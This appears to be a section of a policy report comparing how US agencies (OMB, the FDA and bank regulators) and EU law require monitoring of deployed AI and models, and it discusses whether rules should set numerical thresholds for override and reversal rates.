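### Federal agencies, medical devices and banks in the United States

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-25-21, a memorandum that sets minimum practices for US federal agencies using "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, access to government services. Agencies had a year to adopt the practices, which include testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained human overseers and a way to appeal.

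OMB requires monitoring that can detect changes in the system, its data or its context of use, but doesn't say which signals to use or how large a change must be to matter. Its strongest sanction is requiring an agency to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't follow the minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers plan for version changes by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

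The protocol should include acceptance criteria. For example, the manufacturer of software that finds fractures on X-rays might commit to releasing a retrained version only if it finds at least 92% of fractures overall and 90% in every age group. If it finds 94% overall but 85% among children, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer proposes these numbers, but the regulator reviews them before anyone knows how the new version will perform. The plan covers only intended changes, so it offers little protection against drift in the patients or scanners.

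Bank regulators now give banks more discretion in managing the risks of their models. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced the guidance that banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and tells them to match their practices to their own risks. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the new guidance sets no enforceable standards. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that supervisors will criticise a bank only if weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law, not just for departing from the guidance.

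The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language-model assistant that recommends refusing a loan. The agencies plan to ask for information about generative AI, so this gap may be temporary.

### Should the rules set numbers?

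| Rules | Signals named | Numerical performance thresholds | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 72 | None, only "relevant data" on performance | None | Suspend a system that presents a risk, and correct it |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Types of serious incident | None, only reporting deadlines | Report and investigate |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None | None | Provide safeguards, such as human intervention |
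| Digital Services Act | Complaints, reversals, decision times and error indicators | None | Reverse decisions that a complaint shows to be wrong |
| OMB M-25-21 | None, only kinds of change to detect | None | Mitigate problems, and stop using systems that lack the minimum practices |
| FDA change control plans | Chosen by the manufacturer, reviewed by the FDA | Chosen by the manufacturer, reviewed by the FDA | Don't release a change that fails |
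| US bank guidance | No prescribed list | None | No enforceable requirement |

The EU's stated reason for dropping the binding template is to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The evidence on overrides supports this, since no single override rate is right for every system. A fixed limit would also treat small organisations unfairly, because their rates vary more by chance.

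However, an organisation that sets its own limits can set them so loosely that they never trigger an alert. Flexible rules also make organisations hard to compare. Two offices with identical records would report very different override rates if only one counted reworded letters, so a regulator could not tell from those rates which had the better assistant. Flexible rules also work only if organisations know how to monitor well, and NIST found no trusted guidelines for choosing methods.

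There are strong reasons not to set fixed numbers, but they don't justify leaving definitions open or letting organisations keep their thresholds private. A regulator could define how override and reversal rates are calculated, require each organisation to record its limits in advance, and ask it to explain whenever it loosens one. The FDA's plans show that a regulator can review such commitments without setting the same number for everyone.

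This would be harder under the AI Act. The FDA examines a change control plan before the device goes on sale, but providers of most Annex III systems, including those for benefits, assess their own compliance. Unless an authority later asks for the monitoring plan, there may be no outside check on whether its thresholds are reasonable. A deployer can partly make up for this by asking to see the plan before signing the contract.
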